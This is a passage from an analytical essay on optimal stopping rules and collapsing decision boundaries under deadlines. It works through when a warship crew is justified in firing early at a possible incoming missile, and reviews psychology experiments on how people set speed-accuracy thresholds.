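We can find the best rule under a deadline by working backwards from it. Suppose either error carries a loss of 1, each look carries a loss of 0.01, and the crew must answer by a fixed time. With one look left, a lead of one is enough to stop. The last look could only raise the lead to two or bring it back to zero, where both answers are equally good, so it couldn't give the crew a reason to change its answer. With two looks left, a lead of two is enough for the same reason. With three or more left, the crew should wait for a lead of three, as it would without a deadline. This is a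 collapsing boundary, meaning that the evidence required to stop falls as time runs out. It falls here because the few remaining looks can no longer overturn a smaller lead.

In practice a crew rarely knows its deadline exactly. Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, analyse a decision-maker who knows only how likely the deadline is to come at each moment. With the cost of an error set at 1, they look for the rule that minimises

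expected loss = P(wrong answer before the deadline) + c × expected time + d × P(deadline comes first)

Here c is the price of each unit of time and d is the cost of missing the deadline.

Their proof compares the expected loss from stopping with the expected loss from continuing at each level of belief. Plotted against belief, the loss from stopping is shaped like a tent, with its peak at 0.5, where the decision-maker can only guess, and its lowest points at 0 and 1, where there is no risk of error. For any one plan for continuing, the expected loss is a weighted average of the loss if the hypothesis is true and the loss if it is false, so it plots as a straight line. The decision-maker uses the best plan at each level of belief, so the loss from continuing follows whichever line is lowest there, which gives it the shape of an arch.

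The arch is above the tent at both ends, because someone who is already certain gains nothing by waiting and still faces the harm of delay. The arch therefore either stays above the tent everywhere or drops below it over a single stretch in the middle. For beliefs within that stretch, it is better to keep looking, and the two ends of the stretch are the boundaries.

Frazier and Yu then show that each step of delay adds exactly c to the loss from stopping at a given belief. It adds at least c to the loss from continuing, because the deadline is closer. Continuing therefore never becomes more attractive relative to stopping, so the middle range of beliefs where continuing is better never widens.

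They also state that the boundaries eventually meet if the deadline is certain to come at some point. That is correct when there is a latest possible time for it. But suppose the deadline has the same 5 percent chance of arriving at every step, missing it brings a loss of 2, and waiting brings no other loss. The deadline is then certain to come eventually, but the risk of taking another look never rises. At even odds, taking one of the example's looks and then answering has an expected loss of 0.29 at every step, compared with 0.5 for guessing at once, so the boundaries never meet. They meet only if the danger of running out of time becomes great enough that no further look is worth the risk.

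#### When the boundary need not fall

The proof requires d to be at least 0.5, meaning that the loss from missing the deadline is at least half the loss from an error. If d is smaller, someone at even odds would do better to let the time run out than to answer. Frazier and Yu note that the range of beliefs at which waiting is better may then widen as the deadline approaches. A crew might be in this position with an unidentified drone that could be photographing the ship and will soon be out of range. If the loss is 0.3 for letting it go and 1 for a wrong decision, a crew at even odds should let it go. With the original losses of 1 and 4, d must be at least 0.8, which is the crew's expected loss if it has to choose at a belief of 0.2.

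Frazier and Yu also assume that, as long as the deadline has not arrived, the chance of it arriving in the next moment never falls. Suppose a contact is either a fast missile that would hit within ten seconds or a slow drone that would take several minutes. Once ten seconds have passed safely, an immediate hit becomes less likely. This breaks the assumption, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a falling boundary. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (2025) studies a related problem of testing an uncertain reward before a random deadline. It finds that under its general assumptions the boundary can both rise and fall over time, and can even jump.

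#### Uncertainty about the deadline

The looks in Frazier and Yu's simulations were much weaker than those in the example. Each favoured the right answer with probability 0.55, so about seven in a row carried as much weight as one of the crew's. The deadline came after 40 looks on average in the standard case. When its timing was less certain, the best boundaries moved closer together and began to fall earlier, because time was more likely to run out early. Increasing d, the penalty for missing the deadline, also moved the boundaries earlier, but only roughly in proportion to the logarithm of d. If a ship's deadline behaves similarly, a crew may gain more from better estimating how much time it has than how bad it would be to run out.

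The model predicts that people who are less sure how much time they have will answer sooner and make more errors. An early shot could therefore be a reasonable response to poor information about the missile's arrival time, even if the crew in fact had plenty of time.

### How much a falling boundary gains

A falling boundary may be optimal without being much better than a constant one. Suppose the crew has time for six looks, again with even prior odds, and compare three rules:

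| Rule | Wrong decisions | No decision | Average number of looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a lead of three, and do nothing without it | 1.2% | 23% | 4.2 |
| Wait for a lead of three, but after six looks go with the answer that is ahead, or toss a coin | 5.8% | 0% | 4.2 |
| Wait for a lead of three, but accept two after the fourth look and one after the fifth | 5.8% | 0% | 3.6 |

The crew gains most from being willing to decide at the deadline on a lead smaller than three. If it insists on three to the end, it leaves nearly a quarter of contacts undecided. Lowering the required lead shortly before the deadline saves about half a look, or just under three seconds, without changing the error rate, because the skipped looks could not have reversed the decision. Three seconds may matter a great deal against a missile but would be hard to notice in most other settings.

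Boehm, van Maanen and colleagues (2019) made this comparison in *A theoretical analysis of the reward rate optimality of collapsing decision criteria*. They modelled a task in which a person watches two flashing lights and has to say which flashes more often. A right answer earns 1,000 points and a wrong one loses 500. Each further observation takes away points, for a total of 500 over the 30 observations allowed, and someone who has not answered by then ends up 1,000 points down. The researchers calculated the best changing criterion and the best constant one for 201 combinations of flash rates.

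The best constant criterion earned at least 95 percent of the maximum in 85 percent of the settings when the penalty for each observation rose over time, and in 95 percent when it fell. A falling criterion was clearly better only when the task was fairly hard and the penalty rose. If the task was easy, people would usually answer long before the deadline, and if it was nearly impossible, the best policy under either criterion was to guess at once. The results were similar when the simulated decision-makers had to estimate the flash rates from earlier experience.

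Boehm and colleagues also cite work by Malhotra and colleagues on tasks that mix easy and hard problems. A problem that has gone on for a long time is probably hard, so it can be better to give up on it and move on. But the best boundary fell markedly only when the mixture included both easy and very difficult problems. Boehm and colleagues conclude that a constant boundary may be a robust default.

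That conclusion is less reassuring for a warship's crew. In their task, running out of time was no worse than answering wrongly at the last moment, so a criterion that made people wait too long did limited damage. They also measured average reward over many trials, but a crew can't make up for a missile that hits by doing well against the next one. A constant boundary is still a sensible default for a crew that has plenty of time or that will go with the leading answer when time runs out.

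### Do the first moments call for less evidence?

A falling boundary justifies accepting weaker evidence late in a decision. A recent result suggests accepting it at the very start as well. In the NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper *RNNs reveal a new optimal stopping rule in sequential sampling for decision-making*, Li, Louie and colleagues trained recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next, to decide which of two hidden targets was correct. At each step a network could choose a target or request another clue, and some of the sixteen possible clues were much more informative than others. A correct choice earned 1 point, each clue subtracted between 0.01 and 0.05 points, and in one version of the task the network had to answer within ten steps.

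With the ten-step limit, the networks stopped on weaker evidence towards the end, as the theory predicts. But with or without the limit, they also stopped on weaker evidence in the first few steps than later. Li and colleagues call this "early commitment". They attribute it to the uneven clues, since a few strong ones can quickly provide good enough evidence. They also report a mathematical analysis in which the same pattern is optimal. If they are right, a crew could justify a very early shot on weak evidence even without a deadline.

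The version without a time limit conflicts with the classical result. Wald's theorem requires the looks to be independent draws from the same distribution, but they need not be equally informative. The networks' clues met this condition once the target was set. Their strength varied from draw to draw, but a clue at step 2 was as informative on average as one at step 20, and it cost the same. At a given belief, the network therefore faced the same choice at both steps, so the best boundary must be constant.

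The way Li and colleagues measured the networks' boundary may explain much of the pattern. They averaged the evidence the networks had when they stopped. One clue carried at most 0.8 on their logarithmic scale, so a network that stopped after one clue could not have had more evidence than that, whatever its rule. Yet with the smallest penalty for time and no time limit, the networks were right 96 percent of the time, which corresponds to about 3.3 units of evidence in natural logarithms, or 1.4 in base 10, both well above 0.8. The networks also chose partly at random, sometimes stopping and sometimes continuing on the same evidence. Any stops after the first clue were therefore on weaker evidence than usual, which lowers the average for the early steps even if the underlying tendency to stop never changes.

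Li and colleagues point out that the monkeys in Kira and colleagues' experiment showed a similar pattern. But Kira and colleagues explained it in one monkey with a fixed threshold and noise in the brain's record of the evidence. Suppose the monkey sees the same three shapes on two occasions. Noise makes the evidence seem strong enough on the first occasion, so the monkey stops, but not on the second, so it waits for a fourth shape, which will probably favour the same target. An experimenter who adds up the shapes will find more evidence behind the later decision, although the monkey used the same threshold both times.

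The mathematical analysis did find lower boundaries in the early steps, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it looks only one step ahead instead of working backwards from the end. Their appendix describes taking the value of the next step from the values already calculated for the current one. Repeating such a calculation first gives the best rule for someone with one look left, then for someone with two, and so on. In the crew's example, the required leads would come out as one, two, three, three. If this sequence is read as the passage of time, the boundary seems to start low and rise, but it is a collapsing boundary in reverse. Such a misreading may explain the low early boundaries, and a full backward calculation would settle the matter. Until someone does one, the result gives a crew no reason to accept weaker evidence in the first seconds.

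A low early boundary can also be optimal when the cost of observing falls over time. In Boehm and colleagues' task with falling costs, the best boundary started low, rose as the cost fell, and collapsed only at the deadline. A crew might face such costs if checking a new contact took people away from a missile they would finish dealing with in a few seconds. Time spent on the new contact would do more harm during those seconds than afterwards, so the crew would be right to decide about it on weak evidence or, if possible, to leave it until later.

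Fudenberg and colleagues prove that for any boundary, some pattern of time costs makes it optimal. An investigator can therefore always invent costs that would justify a crew's haste. To judge whether an early shot was reasonable, the investigator has to work out the cost of delay from something other than the shot itself, such as the contact's speed and range.

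## When firing early beats waiting against an incoming missile

How much a crew loses by waiting depends first on how far away it can see the missile. Many anti-ship missiles fly a few metres above the water, where the curve of the Earth hides them from the ship's radar until they are close. *Radar Horizon / Line of Sight*, a page in the Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (1997), gives the usual formula for the distance at which a radar can first see a low target. In metric units it is

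horizon in km = 4.12 × (√antenna height in m + √missile height in m)

For a radar antenna 20 m above the sea and a missile at 5 m, the horizon is about 28 km away. A missile flying at 300 m/s, just below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 90 seconds, and one flying at 900 m/s covers it in about 30. RF Essentials' *Radar Horizon Calculation for Low-Altitude Detection* gives a horizon of 31.8 km for an antenna at 30 m, which adds only 14 seconds of warning against the slower missile and less than five against the faster one. These distances assume ordinary weather, and unusual layers of air can lengthen or shorten the radar's reach. Near a cluttered coast, the radar may not pick out a small missile until it is well inside the horizon.

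The crew can't spend all of this time weighing evidence. *Ship Self-Defense Against Air Threats* (Ousborne, 1993) defines reaction time as the time from detection to missile launch. Part of it is spent forming a track, which means working out the contact's course from successive radar returns. This took some radars of the time several seconds. Other steps have nothing to do with what the contact is. *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024) reports that the Carney's crew had to check whether their weapons could reach a missile and whether anyone was out on deck. The ship's captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, put the whole response at nine to 20 seconds.

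The interceptor also needs time to reach the missile. Suppose it averages 900 m/s and must meet the missile at least 2 km from the ship, since Ousborne warns that debris from a very close intercept could hit the ship. These figures are invented, like those for the looks. The interceptor takes just over two seconds to cover 2 km, so the last useful shot comes about 26 seconds after detection for the fast missile and about 83 seconds after detection for the slow one.

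### How delay removes shots

Interceptors sometimes miss, so a crew wants time to fire again. In the tactic known as shoot-look-shoot, the crew fires, checks whether the missile is still coming and fires again if it is. Here the crew looks to see whether the shot worked, whereas in the invented example it looks for evidence of what the contact is. Glazebrook and Washburn (2004), in *Shoot-Look-Shoot*, explain the tactic's advantage with a weapon that destroys its target nine times in ten. Two shots fired together succeed 99 percent of the time. Firing once, checking and firing again only if necessary succeeds just as often but uses 1.1 shots on average.

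The earlier a crew starts firing, the more shots it can take. Suppose it takes 2 seconds to check the result and launch again. If the crew first fires at the fast missile 17 seconds after detection, the interceptor meets it at about 24 seconds, and the crew barely has time to fire again at 26. If it first fires at 22 seconds, it has no time for a second shot, and by 27 seconds it is too late to fire at all. To get three shots, it would have to fire within a second of detecting the missile.

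Against the slow missile, a crew has time for six shots one after another whether it starts at 17 seconds or 22. The five-second look therefore takes away none of the crew's shots, though it takes away half of them against a fast missile. As the delay grows, the number of lost shots rises in steps, because a look loses the crew a shot only when it runs past the latest time for firing that shot.

### Fire now or look once more

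Seventeen seconds after detecting what may be a fast missile, the crew has two shots if it fires now, one if it takes another look first, and none if it takes two more looks. Each shot stops a real missile with probability 0.7, and the ship can guide only one interceptor at a time. As before, engaging a harmless aircraft counts as a loss of 1 and a missile hit as a loss of 4.

Two shots both fail with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the expected loss from a real missile is 0.36, compared with 1.2 for one shot. If the crew had to fire now or never, the expected loss would be (1 − p) + 0.36p for firing and 4p for holding fire. Firing would be better if the crew's belief p were above 0.216, slightly higher than the threshold of 0.2 that applies when interceptors always work.

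Because the crew can look again, we have to work backwards from its last decision, a method known as backward induction. After the look, the crew has one shot left, and firing it is best above a belief of 0.263. If the crew starts with a belief between about 0.08 and 0.59, it should fire after a threat-like look and hold fire after a reassuring one. It will then engage 20 percent of harmless contacts, get one shot at 80 percent of real missiles and let the other 20 percent through. The two options compare as follows:

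loss from firing now = (1 − p) + 0.36p = 1 − 0.64p

loss from waiting = 0.2 × (1 − p) + (0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 4) × p = 0.2 + 1.56p

The expected losses from firing now and from waiting are equal when the crew's belief that the threat is real is 0.364. At a belief of 0.3, the expected loss is 0.81 for firing now and 0.67 for waiting, so the crew should look again. At 0.5, it is 0.68 for firing now and 0.98 for waiting, so the crew should fire. The chance of another look raises the threshold for firing at once from 0.216 to 0.364, even though looking again gives up one of the two shots.

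The threshold is not very sensitive to these assumptions. If each shot worked nine times in ten, the threshold would be 0.43, because the crew would need its second shot less often. If the crew counted a loss only when an interceptor hit a harmless aircraft, the threshold would be almost unchanged, at about 0.36.

A more serious objection is that a crew with one opportunity left could fire two interceptors together. *Hard and Soft Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*, by Atkinson and Kress, gives the probability that a missile gets through as (1 − k)^N, where k is the probability that one interceptor works and N is the total number the crew is prepared to fire, however it divides them between opportunities. Two interceptors fired together after the look would therefore stop a missile 91 percent of the time, the same as two fired in turn starting now. The crew would lose no protection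 by waiting, but it would use two interceptors on each real missile it engaged instead of an average of 1.3. Atkinson and Kress put the price of an interceptor at between 2 and 10 million dollars.

This weakens the argument for firing early but does not remove it. A ship that can guide two interceptors at once could also fire a pair now and another pair later, and the threshold for doing so is 0.43. Only a ship that could fire everything it needed in one salvo would lose no protection by waiting. The formula also assumes that interceptors fail independently. If the first one misses because the missile swerves too sharply, a second fired alongside it will probably miss too, so the crew needs time to try something else.

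### What justifies an early shot

Firing early can be better than waiting only if looking at the missile first would leave the crew with fewer shots or take time they could use for something else. Otherwise, the crew could look, ignore what they saw and fire, with the same result as firing at once. The danger of the missile alone therefore doesn't justify firing early.

For a crew that would otherwise fire, the comparison comes down to two quantities:

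delay cost = p × (1.2 − 0.36) = 0.84p

value of the look = 0.8 × (1 − p) − 0.2p × (4 − 1.2) = 0.8 − 1.36p

The look spares 80 percent of harmless contacts, but it also makes 20 percent of real missiles appear harmless. The crew should fire early when the loss from delay exceeds the value of the look. If the crew puts the probability of a missile at 0.5, the loss from delay is 0.42 and the look is worth only 0.12, so the crew should fire early. At 0.3, the loss is 0.25 and the look is worth 0.39, so the crew should wait.

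Firing at once can be better because waiting would reduce the ship's chance of survival, as it does here at 17 seconds, or because another look is unlikely to change what the crew does. If the crew's belief that the contact is a threat is above about 0.59, it would fire its last shot even after a reassuring look, so the look doesn't justify any added risk from waiting. Poor sensors have a similar effect at lower beliefs. If a look came out threat-like for 60 percent of threats and 40 percent of harmless contacts, the threshold for firing at once would fall from 0.364 to 0.23. A crew may therefore be right to fire on weaker evidence when it is unlikely to get better evidence in time.

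Having other contacts to handle is another reason to decide early. Suppose the look takes people away from other work and so adds a loss of 0.1, whether or not this contact is a threat. The crew should then fire at once if its belief that the contact is a threat is above 0.32, instead of 0.364, and dismiss the contact without a look if that belief is below 0.12, instead of 0.08.

If the other contacts are also missiles, the loss can be much greater. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, model a defender who fires a fixed number of interceptors in each round and learns at the end of the round which threats remain. A deadline limits the number of rounds and therefore the total number of shots. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors a round, each works with probability 0.7, and there is time for three rounds. If the crew spends the first round looking instead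 of firing, its chance of stopping every missile changes like this:

| Missiles | Chance of stopping all of them if the crew fires at once | After losing one round | After losing two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 92% | 49% |
| 4 | 74% | 24% | 0% |

The same look lowers the crew's chances by 7 percentage points against two missiles and by 50 against four. Chen and colleagues also point out that clearing an attack quickly frees sensors and interceptors for the next wave. But in their model, every target is a threat. If the four contacts might be airliners, firing at once also puts four airliners at risk, so more contacts justify an earlier shot only to the extent that the crew believes they are missiles.

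A fixed deadline justifies accepting weaker evidence only near the deadline. If we add an earlier decision to the example, 12 seconds after detection, the crew can take a five-second look and still have both of its shots.

| Time since detection | Distance of the fast missile | Shots available | Belief above which the crew need not look again before firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 17 km | 2 | 0.70 |
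| 17 seconds | 12 km | 2 | 0.36 |
| 22 seconds | 8 km | 1 | 0.26 |
| 27 seconds | 3 km | 0 | too late to fire |

Even at a belief above 0.70, firing at 12 seconds is only as good as waiting, because no single look could change the crew's decision. The threshold for firing then falls as time runs out, in line with Frazier and Yu's theorem. A captain who fires at 12 seconds on a belief of 0.4 can't justify it by the missile's speed alone. He would have to point to other contacts that needed his crew, or give a reason why the next look would have told them nothing.

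A crew gives up no shots by gathering evidence before the missile appears. Rear Admiral Marc Miguez told CBS that ships in the Red Sea would detect a Houthi surveillance drone and come under attack five or ten minutes later, according to Rev. A crew that has noticed this pattern can raise its base rate as soon as it sees the drone. If the base rate rises from 0.05 to 0.2, a single threat-like look at a new contact brings the belief to 0.5 instead of 0.17. At 17 seconds, the crew should fire if its belief is 0.5 and look again if it is 0.17. To someone who saw only the last few seconds, the crew that fired would seem to have acted on one piece of evidence, although it had also used the drone sighting.

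### Delay that matters only if the threat is real

Wald's rule assigns the same penalty to every look, but losing a shot by waiting matters only if the contact is a missile. This difference affects dismissals more than firings, because a crew that would otherwise hold fire gives up nothing by looking first. Suppose the crew kept both shots but counted a fixed penalty of 0.24 for the look at 17 seconds. It would still fire at once if its belief that the contact was a missile was above 0.364, but it would dismiss the contact without a look if that belief was below 0.14. With the actual loss from delay, it should dismiss without a look only below 0.08, where even a threat-like look would not make firing worthwhile.

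A branch of statistics called quickest detection is built around delay costs of this kind. An observer watches something that starts out normal and may change at an unknown moment, as when an aircraft patrolling at a distance turns and begins an attack. The observer wants to raise the alarm soon after the change but not before it. Liang (2026), in *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models*, gives the standard objective as minimising

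expected loss = P(alarm before the change) + c × expected delay after the change

where c is the price of each unit of delay and a false alarm is a loss of 1. The observer doesn't know whether the change has happened, but has a belief p that it has. Liang shows that, on average, waiting adds a loss of c × p per unit of time. Waiting is therefore almost free while the contact looks harmless and becomes more expensive as the evidence against it grows.

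In the classical version, the best policy is to raise the alarm when p passes a single threshold and otherwise to keep watching. The observer never dismisses the contact, however low p falls, because it could still turn hostile later. Krishnamurthy (2010), in *Bayesian Sequential Detection with Phase-Distributed Change Time and Nonlinear Penalty*, proves that under certain conditions a similar threshold policy is still best when the change can come in several stages, or when the penalty grows exponentially with the delay. An exponential penalty fits a missile attack better, because the last few seconds of delay can do far more harm than the first few.

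Liang's main result is a theorem that a higher penalty for delay never leads an observer to raise the alarm later. It compares a hurried observer with a patient one. Both see the same evidence and lose the same amount from a false alarm, but the hurried observer's delay penalty is at least as high in every situation. Any policy therefore has at least as high an expected loss for the hurried observer, and so does the best available policy. Waiting is thus no worse for the patient observer, and stopping is equally bad for both, so whenever the hurried observer does better by waiting, the patient one does too.

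The theorem holds regardless of the details of the sensor, but it gives only the direction of the effect. Liang calculates the size for a case in which the change comes after 20 units of time on average. The observer should raise the alarm when the belief that the change has occurred reaches 0.17 if each unit of delay is a loss of 0.5, about 0.07 if the loss is 1, and 0.01 if it is 5. A loss of 1 makes one unit of delay as bad as a false alarm, which might be reasonable for sending a crew to battle stations, but hardly for shooting at an airliner. The model also favors waiting partly because a harmless aircraft may turn hostile in the meantime and make the alarm correct, which would be a strange reason to delay firing.

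Liang's theorem doesn't quite fit the missile example, because it assumes that delay leaves the consequences of stopping unchanged, while here delay also makes firing less effective by reducing the number of shots. The prospect of losing a shot lowers the threshold at 17 seconds, as the theorem predicts. But it raises the threshold at 22 seconds from 0.216 to 0.263, because a single shot offers less protection but poses the same risk to a harmless aircraft. So a crew that will lose shots by waiting should be quicker to fire before losing one and slower afterwards.

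### Firing to end the wait

An early shot can also save time by ending the watch on a contact. Psychologists have studied a laboratory version of this, the go/no-go task, in which a person presses a key for one kind of stimulus and does nothing for another. People in these tasks tend to press too readily. In an experiment by Bacon-Macé and colleagues, participants judged whether a briefly shown, noisy image contained an animal. They made false alarms and misses about equally often when they had to answer yes or no to every image, but they answered faster and made more false alarms than misses when they had to respond only to animals.

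Shenoy and Yu argue in *Strategic Impatience in Go/NoGo versus Forced-Choice Decision-Making* that this bias toward pressing may be rational. Pressing the key ends the trial at once, but someone who decides not to press must wait until the deadline. They calculated the best policy for a person who wants to avoid both errors and waiting. In one simulation, an error counted as a loss of 1 and each time step as a loss of 0.01, with 40 steps before the deadline. An immediate press could therefore avoid a loss of up to 0.4 from waiting.

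The best threshold for pressing starts low, because an early press saves the most time. It rises as the time left to save shrinks, then falls again just before the deadline. Like the human participants, the simulated decision-maker made more false alarms than misses and responded faster than in the yes-or-no task. The model also reproduced a finding from a letter task by Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, that people pressed wrongly more often when more of the stimuli called for a press.

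Unlike the recurrent-network study, this case offers a sound reason for accepting weak evidence in the first moments. But there is limited evidence that people actually decide this way. Shenoy and Yu compared their simulations with data that others had already published, and left new predictions for later experiments. They predict, for example, that allowing more time should strengthen the bias, because an early press then avoids a longer wait. They also acknowledge that Gomez and colleagues got very poor fits from models with only one threshold, and much better fits from a model in which people can also silently decide not to press.

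Even if the account is right, it doesn't explain why people treat waiting as undesirable. Participants may want to get on with the next trial or may dislike being unsure, and either would lower the threshold in the same way. The first reason would also apply on a ship if other contacts needed the crew's attention, but the second would be the same thing as the need for closure.

The stakes also matter. In the laboratory, the time saved could be worth nearly half an error. On the ship, a crew with a belief of 0.05 has an expected loss of 0.97 if it fires now and 0.2 if it holds fire. To justify firing, the time saved by no longer watching the contact would have to be worth more than three quarters of an airliner. A comparison with go/no-go tasks might explain why a tired watch officer leaned towards firing, but it could rarely justify the shot.

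### Steps the crew can take back

A crew can respond to a possible missile in many ways that are less drastic than firing at it, such as calling the contact on the radio, turning the ship, launching decoys or jamming the missile's guidance. Like going to battle stations, these steps need much less evidence than firing does.

Suppose launching a decoy adds a loss of 0.02, whether or not the contact is a missile, and gives a real missile a 0.3 chance of missing the ship. If the crew is otherwise holding fire, the decoy reduces the expected loss from a real missile by 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. Launching is therefore worthwhile when the crew's probability that the contact is a missile exceeds 0.02 / 1.2, or about 0.017, which is less than a tenth of the lowest firing threshold in the missile example. Even in quiet waters, the base rate of 0.05 is above this threshold, so a crew could launch the decoy before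 taking its first look.

In their model of missile defence, Atkinson and Kress treat decoys and jamming as "soft measures" in unlimited supply. At each opportunity, the defender uses the soft measure first and fires an interceptor only if the missile still seems dangerous. But Atkinson and Kress note that decoy material and jamming can send the ship's own interceptors off course, and that a crew may waste an interceptor on a missile it doesn't realise it has already disabled. They also count directed-energy weapons as soft measures, and a crew should not assume that those are safe to use on an aircraft it hasn't identified.

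A radio call gives an innocent pilot a chance to turn away and the crew a chance to hear an answer. The call itself does almost no harm, but waiting for an answer can make the crew miss a chance to fire. The crew should therefore call as soon as it has any suspicion and keep preparing to fire while it waits.

Preparing early can also let the crew gather more evidence before deciding whether to fire. Clearing people off the deck and assigning a weapon don't commit the crew to firing, and if it does both while the contact is still doubtful, it will have less to do after deciding to fire. Saving five seconds this way would let the crew take one more look without losing a shot. Ousborne recommends deciding in advance how the ship's systems should respond to different threats, so that operators don't have to work it out during an attack.

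A weapon that the crew can abort in flight makes even the launch partly reversible. An interceptor fired at 17 seconds reaches the contact just before 24 seconds. A five-second look that starts at launch is complete at 22, which leaves nearly two seconds to call the interceptor off. To allow for the fact that a launch is never free, suppose that every engagement adds a loss of 0.1, even if the crew aborts it. The threshold for firing at 17 seconds then depends on how reliably the crew can act on a reassuring look:

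| If the look is reassuring | Threshold for firing at 17 seconds |
|---|---|
| The crew can never abort | 0.39 |
| The crew aborts half the time | 0.32 |
| The crew always aborts | 0.11 |

If the crew can reliably abort its weapon after launch, it can keep both of its shots and still get most of the benefit of looking before firing, so it is right to launch even at a contact that is very probably harmless. But a crew that stops reassessing the contact once it launches needs as much evidence before firing as a crew that cannot abort.

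## How people set their thresholds, and what need for closure changes

A ship's crew has no time to work out the best stopping rule while a contact closes in, but people might come near it through habit or practice. Psychologists usually test this with a cloud of dots on a screen. Some of the dots drift together to the left or right while the rest move at random, and participants press a key for one direction when they are ready. Researchers can use the speed and accuracy of many such answers to estimate where a person's boundaries lie in a diffusion model or a similar model. They call the amount of evidence at which someone stops looking that person's threshold, which is different from the firing threshold.

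To call a boundary too high or too low, researchers need a goal to judge it by. Most use the reward rate, which is the number of right answers per second:

reward rate = proportion right / (average response time + gap between trials + proportion wrong × extra delay after an error)

The best boundary depends heavily on the pace of the task, as the invented example shows. Suppose half of all contacts are threats, and a crew scores a point for each right answer and nothing for a wrong one. If the next contact appears less than about 1.7 looks after the last answer, the crew scores fastest by guessing without looking. If the gap is between about 1.7 and 10 looks, it should go with the first look, and between 10 and about 38 looks it should wait for a lead of two. Extra delays after errors also make a higher boundary more worthwhile. With a gap of five looks, a lead of two becomes better than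 a lead of one once each error adds more than five looks of waiting.

### Too cautious in fast tasks

Most of the early experiments found that people wait for too much evidence. Evans, Bennett and Brown (2018), in *Optimal or not; depends on the task*, summarise them and point out that nearly all used short gaps between trials, where the best policy is to decide very quickly. In experiments by Bogacz and colleagues, about 30 percent of participants set close to the best threshold and the others were too cautious. Simen and colleagues found that participants were about right with two-second gaps but too cautious with gaps of one second or half a second. Starns and Ratcliff found that younger participants were too cautious in most conditions and older ones in all of them.

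Evans and colleagues then slowed the task down. Eighty students each made 1,200 judgments about moving dots, with 0.8 seconds between trials after a right answer and 2.6 seconds after a wrong one. The students were again too cautious in the first few blocks of 60 trials, but from about the tenth block on, their average boundary was close to the best one.

Although students stopped at about the right time on average, some remained far too cautious and about as many remained far too hasty. When Evans and colleagues compared four models of the later blocks, the one that assumed every student used the best boundary fitted worst. The average is therefore weak evidence that a particular watch officer stops at the right time.

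Balci and colleagues and Starns and Ratcliff also found that people became too cautious as a task got harder. Taylor, Brown and Evans (2025), in *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate*, explain that someone with weaker evidence should usually decide sooner, because extra time gains so little. With a gap of 12 looks, the crew in the example should wait for a lead of two, but if its looks were right only 60 percent of the time, it should go with the first one. On a ship, this excess caution would keep a crew querying a contact that its sensors cannot identify.

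One possible reason for the caution is that, when people are unsure where the best boundary lies, stopping too early loses more reward than waiting too long. If contacts come 20 looks apart, the best lead in the example is two. Stopping at one lowers the reward rate by 7 percent, while waiting for three lowers it by only 3 percent. People may also care about being right for its own sake. *Of monkeys and men*, a paper on impatience in perceptual decisions, cites Maddox and Bohil's suggestion that people maximise a mixture of accuracy and reward rate, in which case answering slowly is not an error of judgment.

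Inexperience is another explanation. Two of the three researchers behind the slowed-down task had earlier tested practice and feedback in a faster one. They divided 85 people into groups and later excluded 26 who answered fewer than 70 percent of trials correctly. Some participants learned only whether each answer was right, others also saw their recent speed and accuracy, and a third set got advice on how to change their balance between the two. Every group started too cautious and improved, and those who got advice came very close to the best boundary after about 24 minutes of practice. A crew could get similar feedback in drills, but it faces too few real attacks to learn from them in the same way.

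The goal participants think they are working towards also matters. If a session has a fixed number of trials, a student who wants the most points should take as long as necessary over each one, and only a student who wants the most points per minute should hurry. Researchers had therefore often assumed that people would do better in sessions of fixed duration, where the two goals coincide. Taylor and colleagues found no advantage. In their first experiment, students with no stated goal gave 0.40 right answers per second when the number of trials was fixed and 0.33 when the time was fixed. Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues (2015), in *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making*, also report near-optimal reward rates when people combined information from different senses.

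Untrained participants in these tasks stop too late more often than too soon, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a wish to end uncertainty dominated most people's decisions. Some people may still have a strong wish for closure, as may most people under fire, but a hasty decision needs a more specific explanation than general human impatience.

### Do people accept less evidence as time passes?

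These comparisons assume that a person's boundary stays constant during a decision, but a boundary that falls over time can do better when a task mixes easy and very hard trials. Suppose half of all contacts give the usual looks and half give looks that are no more informative than a coin toss. If the first six looks at a contact split three to three, the probability that its looks are uninformative rises from 50 to 79 percent, so there is less to gain from another look.

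In *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making*, Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues looked for falling boundaries in two monkeys and six people who judged moving dots of varying difficulty. They estimated each boundary's shape and then calculated what penalty on time would make that shape optimal. For both monkeys and people, the penalty stayed about level briefly and then rose. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that for any boundary, some penalty on time would make it optimal, so the rise describes the participants' growing urgency but doesn't show that it was reasonable.

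Earlier researchers had matched people's accuracy and average speed well with constant boundaries. But when Drugowitsch and colleagues tried to match the whole spread of response times, including those of wrong answers, constant boundaries fit some participants badly.

Bhui (2019), in *Testing Optimal Timing in Value-Linked Decision Making*, designed a task in which theory gives a specific falling boundary. Twenty-three students at Caltech watched one group of dots move left, another move right, and the rest move at random. The pay for choosing a direction was proportional to the number of dots moving that way. Someone who still couldn't decide after a long look could infer that the two groups were nearly equal, so that a wrong choice would lose very little. The approximately optimal boundary is

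boundary at time t = 1 / (2c × (1/σ² + t/α²))

where c is the price of each unit of time, σ is how much the two directions' values vary, and α is the noise in the evidence. The boundary falls faster when σ is large relative to α, because a long delay is then a clearer sign that the two values are close.

Falling boundaries fitted better than constant ones for 21 of the 23 students, and the theoretical formula was the best of the three models for 16. All the models reproduced average speed and accuracy, but only falling boundaries explained why very long decisions were so rare. Accuracy also fell by about one percentage point with each extra second. Falling boundaries predict this pattern, but it could also arise with a constant boundary if some trials are harder for a reason the model omits, since those trials will be both slower and less accurate. Bhui kept the models simple and acknowledges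 that this limits the conclusion.

In Bhui's task, it makes sense to hurry when two groups of dots are hard to tell apart, because they are worth almost the same. That reason doesn't apply on a ship, where a missile that is hard to tell from an airliner is as dangerous as any other missile.

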